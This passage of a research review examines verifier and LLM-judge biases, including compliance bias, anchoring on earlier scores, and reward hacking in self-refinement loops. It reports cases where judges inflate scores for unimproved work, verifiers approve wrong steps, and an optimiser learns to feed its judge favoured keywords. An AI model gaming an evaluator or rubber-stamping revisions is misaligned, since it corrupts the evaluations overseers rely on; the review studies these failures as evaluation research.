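| Policy at step 180 | 48.58 | 65.67 |
| Policy at step 240 | 49.44 | 67.22 |
| Fine-tuned on CoRe | 51.07 | 72.11 |

After 240 steps of training as a solver, the model was no better as a verifier than at the start. Sun and colleagues conclude that verification is "orthogonal" to reasoning, but the scores support only the narrower claim that this kind of solver training did not improve this kind of verification. More capable models did better than the CoRe verifier on MathVerse, where the score was 52.34 with GPT-4o as the verifier and 53.55 with Gemini-2.5-Flash, but they did worse on MMMU.

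The quality of the verifier changed the results even though the rule for hiding past critiques stayed the same, so hiding them doesn't compensate for a verifier that judges badly.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

Appendix E comes closest to testing the asymmetry. Sun and colleagues compare their method during training with two variants that incorporate verifier responses. Their method's accuracy peaks at 0.75 at step 180, while the variants level off at 0.70 and 0.71. By step 240, the verifier averages 327 tokens with their method and 391 with the variant that includes its previous responses. They conclude that extra verifier responses in the model's context add overhead without improving performance.

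It is unclear which model received the old critiques in these variants. If it was the verifier, this is the comparison that Appendix A.3 calls for. But equation 7 also gives the policy only the latest critique, so the variants may instead have given the policy several old ones. In that case, the experiment tested whether a cluttered context hurts a solver, which has no bearing on bias in the verifier. The two variants might even differ in which model received the critiques. The token counts don't settle this. The verifier's instructions alone run to about 400 words, which is more than 327 tokens, so the counts presumably cover only what the verifier wrote, and either change could have made it write more.

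Even if the critiques did go to the verifier, the drop in accuracy could come from compliance bias, anchoring on old verdicts, or a longer context that made the image harder to use. If the verifier was trained on contexts without critiques, as the fine-tuning formula implies, the variant might also have done worse just because the input was unfamiliar. The drop would be more impressive if the verifier was trained on whole dialogues, since the variant's input would then have been the more familiar kind.

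Sun and colleagues report only accuracy and token counts. Accuracy could fall because the verifier approved more wrong steps, rejected more right ones or wrote worse critiques. Counting false approvals would have narrowed these possibilities.

The gap is also hard to interpret without the number of test problems. The difference between 0.75 and 0.70 is about one standard error if each method answered 200 separate problems, and about two and a half if each answered 1,000. Comparing the highest points of several noisy curves adds some uncertainty, as does the lack of repeated training runs. The result somewhat favours hiding critiques from at least one part of the system, but it is weak evidence that a verifier rewards answers for following its critiques.

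### Three false approvals with the critiques hidden

The case studies show what can go wrong even when the critiques are hidden. Sun and colleagues say these runs followed equation 8. Some transcripts contain editorial remarks, such as a note that the solver's reasoning barely changed between turns, so they are better read as illustrations than as complete logs.

**The half-angle rule.** Two chords cross at a point E inside a circle. Angle BEC is 110 degrees, and the task is to find angle BDC, where D is on the circle. The answer key gives 35 degrees. The verifier in this run is the base model, without fine-tuning.

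The policy sensibly starts by writing that E is not necessarily the centre of the circle. The verifier scores this step 0 and responds that the policy is overcomplicating the problem. It suggests halving 110, because an angle at the rim is half of the angle inside the circle that spans the same arc. But that rule holds only when the inside angle is at the centre, and the policy had just written that E might not be. The policy follows the suggestion and gets 55. The verifier scores this step 1 for following the standard "half-angle" pattern, then accepts 55 as the final answer.

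This looks exactly like the failure in Appendix A.3, yet the verifier supposedly couldn't see its earlier suggestion. The verifier may have made the same mistake twice, and the policy's step also repeated the faulty reasoning back to it.

In the CoRe verifier's run on the same problem, the policy chooses 35 degrees on the basis of an invented theorem. The verifier's critique identifies the theorem as a baseless hallucination but gives the step full marks (r_ver = 1). The policy then gives the same answer with almost no argument, and the verifier accepts it. Sun and colleagues present this run as the success among the four verifiers they compare, and the final answer does match the key, but the first score contradicts the critique. An earlier critique couldn't have caused this contradiction, because it happened on the first turn.

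A picture shows four buckets with five baseballs in each, and the question is how many balls there are. The correct answer is 20. The policy first asks how many are in one bucket, and the verifier tells it to find that number and multiply by four. The policy then states that each bucket holds six. The verifier confirms the six and tells it to multiply by four. The policy answers 24, and the verifier accepts.

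Sun and colleagues describe this as a verifier that hallucinates a visual detail and forces the policy off a path that might have been correct. In the transcript, though, the wrong count of 6 first appears in the policy's output. The verifier approved that count and then based an instruction on it. By the last turn, the policy had followed the instruction fully, so compliance bias would have favoured approval if the critique had been visible. With the critique hidden, the policy's own steps still contained the 6, and 6 times 4 is 24, so the verifier could catch the error only by going back and counting the balls.

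The verifier's instructions may also have contributed. They require it to check every turn for errors, but the condition for ending the conversation is only that the policy provides a "correctly formatted final answer". In the baseball case, the verifier's last comment is that the answer is properly formatted and computed. This stopping rule may cause some false approvals regardless of what the verifier can remember.

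The last case returns to the circle problem, with the step-240 policy as the verifier. The policy first chooses 55 degrees because the diagram looks symmetric. The verifier scores this 0 and prompts the policy for a justification. The policy then assumes that two arcs are equal, and the verifier scores that 0 too, because nothing in the problem supports the assumption. On the third try, the policy repeats essentially the same reasoning, but the verifier scores it 1 and describes the assumption as "contextually appropriate".

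Compliance bias doesn't explain this case, because the policy never supplied the justification the verifier asked for. Anchoring doesn't explain it either, since two scores of 0 should have lowered the third. The verifier's clean context contained no record of its rejections, only the policy's steps, which now repeated the same assumption several times without any visible objection. Seeing its earlier critiques might have prevented this false approval.

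### A comparison that would settle it

The first experiment needs no training. Researchers would collect steps that were written after a rejection and whose validity they can check against the image. Some would follow the verifier's critique and others would not. They would need many wrong steps that followed a wrong critique, which they could produce by planting false readings in the critiques. The same frozen verifier would then score every step twice, once in the context of equation 8 and once with the earlier critiques restored. Sun and colleagues already run their verifier at temperature zero, which removes most of the chance variation between the two scores.

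The test should measure how much more the visible critiques raise the false approval rate for wrong steps that complied with them than for wrong steps that did not. Suppose that restoring the critiques raised false approvals from 25% to 40% among wrong steps that complied, and from 20% to 22% among those that did not. Of the 15-point rise among the steps that complied, 2 points would reflect the general effect of a longer context with old verdicts in it, and the other 13 would be compliance bias. The test should also include valid steps, to find out whether hiding the critiques makes the verifier reject more of them.

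For a fair test, the researchers would fine-tune one verifier on contexts with critiques and another on contexts without, then score the steps with both. Otherwise, the effects of unfamiliar input could be mistaken for bias. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would also require about 1,100 wrong steps in each context if the two sets are separate, and possibly fewer if they are the same steps. CoRe has 1,406 hallucinated steps, but the verifier has already trained on them, and probably few of them came from following a bad critique.

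A second experiment would measure the effect on training. Researchers would run Guided-GRPO several times with each verifier, keeping the policy's context as in equation 7 and changing only what the verifier sees. They would check a sample of approved steps against the images at regular intervals, then test each final policy with and without its verifier. If the critiques cause compliance bias and the policy learns to exploit it, false approvals of steps that follow a critique should increase faster in the runs where the verifier sees its past critiques.

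## Do language-model judges lean on earlier verdicts they can see?

Sun and colleagues did not score the same steps with and without old critiques in view, but other researchers have run similar comparisons with earlier scores, labels and opinions. In the simplest version, a language model judges the same text twice, once with an earlier verdict in its context and once without. That verdict usually comes from another reviewer or has no stated source. Experiments on a model's own earlier output mostly concern answers it gave, not scores it awarded. The source matters because another reviewer's verdict can add evidence, but a judge's own earlier verdict on the same material does not.

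### Eight judges and a failing score

The largest of these experiments used scores with no stated source. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of deliberately middling quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models then scored every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

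- no metadata, so the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide
- a note that the text was a revision
- the same note plus an attempt number and a prior score

The prior score was a random number below 3.99, so it was always a fail and was unrelated to the text. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (a setting for how random the output is). Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the full-metadata and no-metadata conditions.

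| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
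| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw an earlier failing score, although two of the seven lowered theirs only slightly. The two increases in acceptance rate are within the margin of error. A small shift in score can still change many decisions if the scores lie close to the pass mark. Gemma-2-9B's mean score fell by only 0.07, but its acceptance rate fell by nearly 6 percentage points. A verifier that outputs only 0 or 1 would be vulnerable to this problem.

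The effect did not depend consistently on model size or temperature. It was weakest for code reviews, where the average fall was 0.047, compared with 0.282 for creative writing, 0.322 for summaries and 0.338 for factual answers. Factual answers shifted the most even though they can be checked, so having more to check in code may not explain its smaller fall. With five texts in each category, the difference could also reflect the particular texts. The large number of evaluations makes the average for each text precise, but it does not make 20 texts representative of all writing. None of the eight judges is among the leading models of late 2026.

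### Was it the number or the failure?

In people, anchoring usually depends on the size of the number they see first. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

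GPT-4.1 did not always behave this way. On one creative-writing text, its average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full metadata. The probability of it writing the digit 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%, and a prior score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one of 3.9. On one of the summaries, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, which looks more like ordinary anchoring.

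The full metadata also included an attempt number, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the score. A version with an irrelevant number in place of the score would help isolate that effect.

### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. Human reviewers had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier based on Llama-3-8B had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge the messages again.

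On the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.62% of the time (48 messages) with no metadata and 22.97% of the time with a revision note. When it also saw the classifier's wrong label, the figure fell to 11.26% (25 messages).

For the 219 messages that the classifier got right, the researchers picked a wrong label at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without metadata, it switched 17 (10.18%) to the wrong label it was shown.

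Giving the earlier label some weight may still have been reasonable, despite these errors. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messages (48.8%), while the classifier had been right on 49.7%. If two equally accurate reviewers make different mistakes, each can learn something from the other. This reasoning doesn't apply to a verifier that rereads its own verdict on the same image.

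### Reasoning step by step and ignoring the metadata

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether two additions to GPT-4.1's instructions could keep it from being swayed by the history it could see. One required it to analyse the text step by step against each criterion before scoring. The other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They tried both on one summary and on the 441 messages.

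| Added instruction | Summary score, without and with metadata | Wrong labels corrected, without and with metadata | Correct judgements switched to the wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25, 3.82 | 21.6%, 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46, 3.83 | 36.9%, 22.5% | 13.4% |
| Warning | 4.50, 4.04 | 29.7%, 22.5% | 4.3% |

Neither instruction reduced the effect on the summary. Step-by-step analysis raised GPT-4.1's score without metadata but barely changed its score with metadata, so the gap grew from 0.43 to 0.63. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer affected GPT-4.1's score, but the gap was still 0.46.

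The warning helped on messages the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.43% whether or not it could see the wrong label, although the margin of error allows for a fall of about 5 percentage points. The warning helped less on messages the classifier had got wrong. GPT-4.1 made twice as many corrections as it did when it saw the label without a warning, but still fewer than when it couldn't see the label.

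A warning is therefore worth testing when a judge needs to see the history, but one that works on one task may not work on another. When the judge doesn't need the metadata, Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving it out.

### What a failing score can't show about obedience

The judges in the main experiment scored the same text in every condition, even when the metadata described it as a revision. A real revision might have fixed the faults behind the low score. There was also no critique, so the judges had no instructions to check the text against. The experiment therefore tests anchoring and not compliance bias, which would raise the score of a revision that followed the critique instead of lowering it.

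Kapetanovic and colleagues used only failing scores because texts that pass don't normally return for another round. Their results therefore don't show whether a high earlier score would raise the next one. A different experiment suggests it might not. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added notes about earlier reviewers to otherwise unchanged answers. When a note said most reviewers had been dissatisfied, Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by an average of 1.56 on a scale from 1 to 10. When a note said most had been satisfied, it also lowered its scores, by about 0.46, whereas a simple pull towards the earlier verdict would have raised them.

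Llama-3.1-8B was also the only judge that showed no clear shift in the experiment with failing scores. The form of the verdict evidently matters, so a developer can't show that a judge is unaffected by earlier verdicts by testing it with only one kind of note.

Scores also change for reasons unrelated to verdicts. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), five judges changed 35% to 49% of their scores when the prompt included a different answer that had earned full marks. But on the same two benchmarks, they changed 16% to 34% of their scores when the scoring guide used Roman numerals instead of ordinary ones. Counting every changed score as an effect of the earlier verdict would therefore exaggerate that effect. The direction of the changes is more informative, as is a comparison with a control prompt of similar length and format.

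### Credit for having been revised

A verifier that sees its old critique can also detect that the new step is a response to it, and might score the step higher for having been revised, even if the revision didn't help. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) list this "refinement-aware" bias among twelve biases in language-model judges. They gave six judges refined answers to 500 open-ended questions, first without and then with each answer's refinement history.

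| Judge | Refined answer alone | With its history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Claude-3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |

Four judges gave slightly higher scores with the history and two gave lower ones. Ye and colleagues' error rate for this bias ignores whether scores rise or fall, so it treats ChatGPT's lower scores and Claude-3.5's higher scores as the same kind of error. The direction of the change is essential to measuring compliance bias, and these averages don't show a general tendency to reward revision.

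Xu and colleagues found a larger effect when they added a sentence saying that the response had been carefully revised and professionally refined, again without changing the answer. Llama-3.1-8B raised its scores on all nine benchmarks, by 0.41 to 1.15 (about 0.78 on average). Their sentence praises the work, whereas "this is a revision" could just as easily suggest that the first attempt was poor. GPT-4.1 lowered its score for the creative-writing text when given that plainer note.

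None of this shows what happens when a revision follows an instruction that the judge can read. Ye and colleagues came closest with their histories, but they compared average scores and did not separate revisions that followed bad advice from those that followed good advice.

### Separating a changed answer from a changed judge

When a model revises an answer after reading someone's comments, the comments can affect the score by making the answer better or worse and by changing how the judge rates it. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) measured these two effects separately in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*.

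Four models answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each model then saw responses attributed to six named people, who all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were evenly split. After that, it answered again. Judges rated the revised answer twice, once without the six responses and once with them.

The responses clearly changed the model's answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each revised answer supported the wrong claim. The average was 14.2% when the model had seen no responses, 9.0% when all six people were right and 32.6% when all six were wrong. Wrong responses therefore raised support for the wrong claim more than correct responses lowered it.

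The judges also changed their ratings of identical answers, but in different directions. On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when it could see that everyone had been right and lower ratings when everyone had been wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. Averaging over the six judges could have hidden most of these changes.

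The judges were not very good at recognising right answers on their own, which may have made them easier to influence. Without an answer key, the four open-weight judges gave known right answers an average score of 3.91 out of 5 and known wrong answers 2.32. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60.

These are other people's opinions, not the judge's own verdicts, but the design is close to what a test of compliance bias needs. Guerra and colleagues estimate how ratings change with whether the six people were right, but they don't separate answers that agreed with those people from answers that did not. Without that split, a higher rating after six wrong responses could mean that the judge rewarded the answer for repeating the wrong claim or for rejecting it.

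### A model's own earlier answer

Models treat their own earlier answers differently from other people's. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then asked it for a final answer. It could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the letters "xx" replaced it. Some prompts also included advice from a fictional second model and stated that model's supposed accuracy.

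Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When advice contradicted the first answer, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer.

The researchers also compared Gemma's confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule would justify. With no advice and the first answer hidden, the two matched almost exactly. With the first answer visible, Gemma had no new information but was overconfident by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, as it would be if it counted the same evidence twice.

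Kumaran and colleagues tested whether any visible answer would have this effect by telling Gemma that the first answer came from a different model. The effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, which is not a significant difference.

This result is relevant to compliance bias because a critique often contains an answer. In the bakery example, the verifier states in its critique that Monday's bar stands at 20. If the verifier sticks to its own visible reading, as Gemma stuck to its latitudes, it will also accept a step that repeats that reading. The verifier could therefore reward compliance without checking whether the policy had followed the critique.

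The comparison is limited because Gemma was choosing between answers, not scoring somebody else's work. Gemma could also correct a visible mistake when the evidence was easy to check. In another test, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time. A verifier might likewise correct its own misreading of a chart if the chart is clear, but not if it is blurred.

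The layout of a conversation may affect how strongly a model favours its own output. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models identical answers, either in the model's own turn of a chat or in the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in answers from their own turn, depending on the measure of confidence. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models that checked code and tool use were also more lenient towards work in their own turns. Telling them they had written the work made little difference by itself.

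Both studies concern a model's own work, not its verdicts on someone else's, but they suggest that a critique might influence a verifier more when it appears in the verifier's own turn than when it is quoted in the user's message. Kapetanovic and colleagues put the prior scores in the user's message, so their results may understate the influence of a real chat history.

### A judge's own earlier verdict

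Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how judges treat verdicts that really are their own. Fifteen models compared pairs of responses and said which was better and why. Wu then calmly told each judge that it had preferred the response it had rejected, and asked it to elaborate. The judge's original verdict and reasons were still in its context.

Nine of the fifteen judges accepted the false account of their original preference at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had called response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After Wu told the model it had preferred A, it praised A as direct and focused. Judges accepted the false account more often when their original preference had been weak.

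Wu repeated the test with judges that had given only a choice the first time, without reasons. Acceptance rose significantly for four of the fifteen judges, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. For these judges, a visible explanation helped keep the second judgement in line with the first. That is useful if the first judgement was sound, but it would also help preserve a mistake.

Seeing the earlier verdict did little to stop judges from giving in to open pressure. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which response the judge had preferred but pressed it to change its verdict. Among the thirteen judges with a clean version of this test, the median judge gave in 91.4% of the time. A policy that argued with its verifier might therefore influence it more than the verifier's own earlier critique does.

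Wu's experiment tests judges on their own verdicts. It shows that most judges can use a visible record of their verdict, and that many will still abandon the verdict when someone pushes them to. The experiment has no condition in which the judge starts again with the first verdict removed, and no revised answer for the judge to score, so it doesn't measure how much more often a judge approves a wrong answer because the answer made the changes the judge had asked for.

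## What happens when author and judge share a history over many rounds?

Most of the judges described so far scored texts that had not been revised to satisfy them. Compliance bias can only occur when there is a revision to judge, so experiments with repeated rounds are closer to testing it. In these experiments, one model writes a text, a judge critiques and scores it, and the author revises it for the next round. The models' weights stay fixed. The main worry is *reward hacking*, in which the score rises but the quality it should measure does not. The term usually refers to training, but reward hacking can also happen within a single conversation.

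### Rising scores for essays that weren't improving

Pan, He and colleagues ran an early direct test in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (July 2024). They took 23 human-written personal essays from college applications and had the same model play both author and judge. The judge commented on each essay and scored it from 1 to 10 against a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. The author then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original. They ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4.

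They also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays against the same rubric. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run. Finally, an "offline" judge scored the essays. It was the same model with the same rubric, but it saw one essay at a time, had no record of the earlier rounds and did not influence the rewriting.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores, which stalled and fell for the last version. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. Grammar was the only part of the rubric where scores from both the humans and the judge in the loop kept rising.

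The offline judge provides the best evidence here for judging in a clean context. It had the same weights as the judge in the loop and scored the same essays, so apart from chance, any difference in their scores must come from the rest of their contexts. A general bias toward GPT-3.5's own prose can't explain the gap, because the offline judge would have the same bias.

But the offline judge lacked the earlier drafts and scores as well as the critiques. A judge that can see a weak first draft may give the latest one credit for progress. The inflated scores could therefore reflect compliance bias, comparison with older drafts, or a general bonus for revision. Anchoring on low early scores would have pulled the later scores down, so it can't be the main cause.

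### What the judge asked for and what it got

One run that Pan and colleagues print might be an example of compliance bias. The essay is about a student who learns to lead a school choral speaking team. The judge first said the essay lacked vivid sensory descriptions and gave it 5 for detail. The rewrite described the same howling wind, passing car, heavy rain and muddy trousers in slightly different words. The judge then praised its "vivid sensory descriptions" and gave it 8.

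Next, the judge asked for deeper reflection on the experience and how it had shaped the student's leadership style. The author added two closing sentences saying that the experience had shaped the student's understanding of leadership and influenced their leadership style. The judge praised the essay for including "a deeper reflection on the broader implications" and raised its depth score from 7 to 9.

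In the following round, the author returned the essay unchanged. The judge repeated its praise almost word for word, but lowered the depth score to 8 and the detail score from 9 to 7. It had not asked for changes in the previous round, so the author hadn't ignored a request. The drop suggests that scores could move two points by chance alone, and the earlier rises were only two and three points. The run illustrates compliance bias well, but it can't show that the critiques caused the rises.

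A judge might also have rewarded the two new sentences without seeing the request, just because they mention leadership and reflection. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that learned to supply keywords its judge was sensitive to, because copying the wording was easier than being precise. Hiding old critiques doesn't protect a judge from this, because the keywords are in the work itself.

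### The same history or different histories

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. Each saw either one or three, which gave four settings. The table shows the gap between the scores from GPT-3.5 as judge and those from the human raters.

| | Judge saw one earlier round | Judge saw three earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Author saw one | Clear gap | Not statistically significant |
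| Author saw three | Not statistically significant | Larger gap |

When the judge saw three rounds of critiques but the author saw only one, the gap was not significant. This suggests that seeing critiques is not enough on its own to inflate a judge's scores. The length of the history can't explain the inflation either, since there was a clear gap when both roles saw only one round.

Pan and colleagues suggest that, because both roles are played by the same model, they misread the rubric in the same way when they work from the same history. The author then writes text that the judge scores too highly. If so, giving the two roles different contexts helps by making their mistakes less alike, whichever role sees less. The four settings therefore support asymmetry more clearly than forgetting. The evidence for forgetting comes from the offline judge.

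Neither result is conclusive. Each setting had 23 essays, so a real gap could still miss significance. A significant gap in one setting but not in the other doesn't establish that the two gaps differ, and Pan and colleagues report no direct test of the difference. The author also wrote different essays in each setting, so part of the difference could come from the essays rather than the judging.

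None of the four settings in Pan and colleagues' experiment matches *Guided Verifier*, in which the policy sees the latest critique but the verifier sees none of its own earlier critiques. Every judge that guided the rewriting could see at least one earlier round. The offline judge saw no earlier rounds, but the author never received its comments.

### Do newer models behave the same way?

GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its scores as judge were still higher than the human scores, but the human scores also rose for the later versions. Pan and colleagues take this as a hint that stronger models may be less vulnerable. But two models can't establish a trend, and both are now far behind the leading models. There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with models from 2025 or 2026.

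In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) used a similar loop with newer models. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised research papers for four rounds with a Sonnet reviewer. In each round, the system kept the best of three candidate revisions. Selecting revisions this way can raise the score even when the papers don't improve.

Nguyen and Bagci report that two Haiku or Sonnet reviews of the same unchanged paper differed by about 4 points out of 100 on average. If these differences follow a normal distribution, picking the highest-scoring of three equally good drafts adds about 3 points to the score by luck.

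Their reviewers also criticized errors without lowering their scores much. When the researchers planted five wrong numbers in a paper, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points. Similarly, in the *Guided Verifier* run, the verifier identified an invented theorem and still gave the step full marks. The paper reviews were fresh calls with no memory of earlier ones, so hiding old critiques wouldn't have helped.

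Other recent loops give mixed results:

- In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), research agents reviewed and revised their own work for up to three rounds at each stage. Revising the paper itself tended to leave the score unchanged or lower it.
- In *AppliedScientist* (2026), the average score of 30 papers rose from 5.37 to 6.53 under the reviewer that guided the revisions. A separate reviewer also recorded a rise, so the papers probably did improve. But 6.53 is the average for each paper's best revision, so it includes some luck.
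- In *HLER* (2026), a system for economic research, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. A real improvement could easily look like this, since clarity is easier to fix, but so could a reviewer's taste for smoother prose.

These comparisons concern who scored the work and how the system selected it, so they don't show what would have happened if the same judge had seen more or less of its own history.

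### Scores can drift upwards without a visible history

An earlier study, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), shows that a judge's scores can gradually become less accurate even if it never sees its old critiques. Six models critiqued and revised their own work for up to ten rounds. They translated from four less widely used languages into English, wrote texts that contained a list of required concepts, and solved maths problems. When a model scored a translation, it saw the source text and the latest translation but not its earlier critiques.

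The researchers defined *self-bias* as the model's score minus the true score. In translation, a perfect text scored 0 and the worst scored −25. One graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from before the first round and after the tenth. GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.06 to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. According to the student's scores, none of the three models had measurably improved its translations.

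In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as one about four rats that had developed diabetes. Two revisions changed a few words but kept the mistake. The human scores for the three versions were −11, −12 and −11. GPT-4 scored them −11, −10 and 0, which means it found serious errors in the first version but none in the third, which was just as bad.

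Compliance bias can't explain this growth if the judge doesn't know what it asked for. A better explanation is that the system kept a revision only when the model gave it a higher score, which selects for errors in the revision's favour. Suppose a model's scores are correct on average, but each has a random error. If ten revisions are all as good as the original, the highest of the eleven scores will still be about 1.6 standard deviations too high on average.

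Xu and colleagues found the same pattern without any rounds of revision. They sampled several translations of each sentence and had the model choose the best one. LLaMA2-7B's self-bias rose from 8.75 with one sample to 14.1 with four and 20.9 with thirty-two, and DeepSeek-MoE's rose from 14.8 with one sample to 18.5 with thirty-two. Having more of its own outputs to choose from can therefore be enough to inflate a model's scores. Pan and colleagues accepted every rewrite, so this kind of selection doesn't explain their result.

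Giving the model better evidence helped more than shortening its memory. When Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own feedback with feedback from a scorer that had access to a correct reference translation, self-bias fell and the translations improved. In the mice example, the human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1, even though the feedback only located and classified the errors without correcting them.

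*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) deals with the same problem when measuring whether revisions help. It uses a language model to give feedback but a program or an answer key to score the revisions. If a second model scored them and made errors similar to the first's, a revision that followed bad advice would count as an improvement.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

A simple way to remove the history is to open a new session and paste in only the finished work. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work (code, technical documentation and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that were planted errors) with recall (the share of planted errors that were reported).

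| What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the text, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The whole session that produced the text | 27.1% |
| The text and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The whole session and its own first review | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper gave 24.6% for a single same-session review and described the fresh session's lead as significant. In the second version, Song excluded one of the three same-session runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote its results file, so he could not confirm that they came from the model. Without that run, the lead shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer significant (p = 0.26).

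The lead over a second review in the same session remained significant (p = 0.004). The second reviewer could see its own first review, as a verifier can when its old critiques stay in the context. It reported about as many problems as a single same-session review, but only 21.0% of them were planted errors, compared with 26.2% for the single review. The second review brought no gain, although the apparent drop in F1 wasn't significant in the run Song tested.

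Language complicates the comparison because the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean, the language of the texts, while the fresh-session reviewers wrote in English. Claude may review better in English, but the program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean descriptions of those errors, so it may have missed some correct findings written in English. These two effects work in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown.

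The follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), comes closer to comparing a verifier that sees its old critiques with one that doesn't. It used the same 30 texts, with almost all reviews in Korean. After a first review, a second reviewer in a new session received the text alone, the text with the first reviewer's questions, or the text with those questions and an author's answers. The table gives average counts per text, combining the findings from both reviews. Song's F1 counts duplicates as false alarms, and the last column recalculates F1 from the averages with duplicates left out.

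| Reviews | Planted errors found | False alarms | Duplicates | F1 | F1 without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review only | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% | 41% |
| Second reviewer saw the text | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% | 35% |
| Second reviewer also saw the questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3% | 35% |
| Second reviewer also saw questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% | 37% |

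(These F1 scores are higher than in the first study mainly because Song improved the matching program.)

The reviewer that saw the earlier questions seems to do 3 percentage points better than the one that saw only the text. The whole advantage comes from producing fewer duplicates, because it could see what the first reviewer had already covered. With duplicates excluded, the two do equally well. Song ran the text-only version once and the others three times, and didn't test the difference between these two versions.

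Seeing the earlier feedback therefore did no clear harm in this experiment, but the experiment was unlikely to reveal compliance bias. Nobody revised the text between reviews, so the second reviewer could not reward changes for following the earlier feedback. It was also looking for errors rather than deciding whether to approve the work.

The answers caused a different problem, which Song calls "review target drift". In one pilot case, three of the second reviewer's four new findings criticised the author's answers instead of the text. Song then told the reviewer to use the answers just for reference, but false alarms fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per text. A verifier with compliance bias would make a similar mistake.

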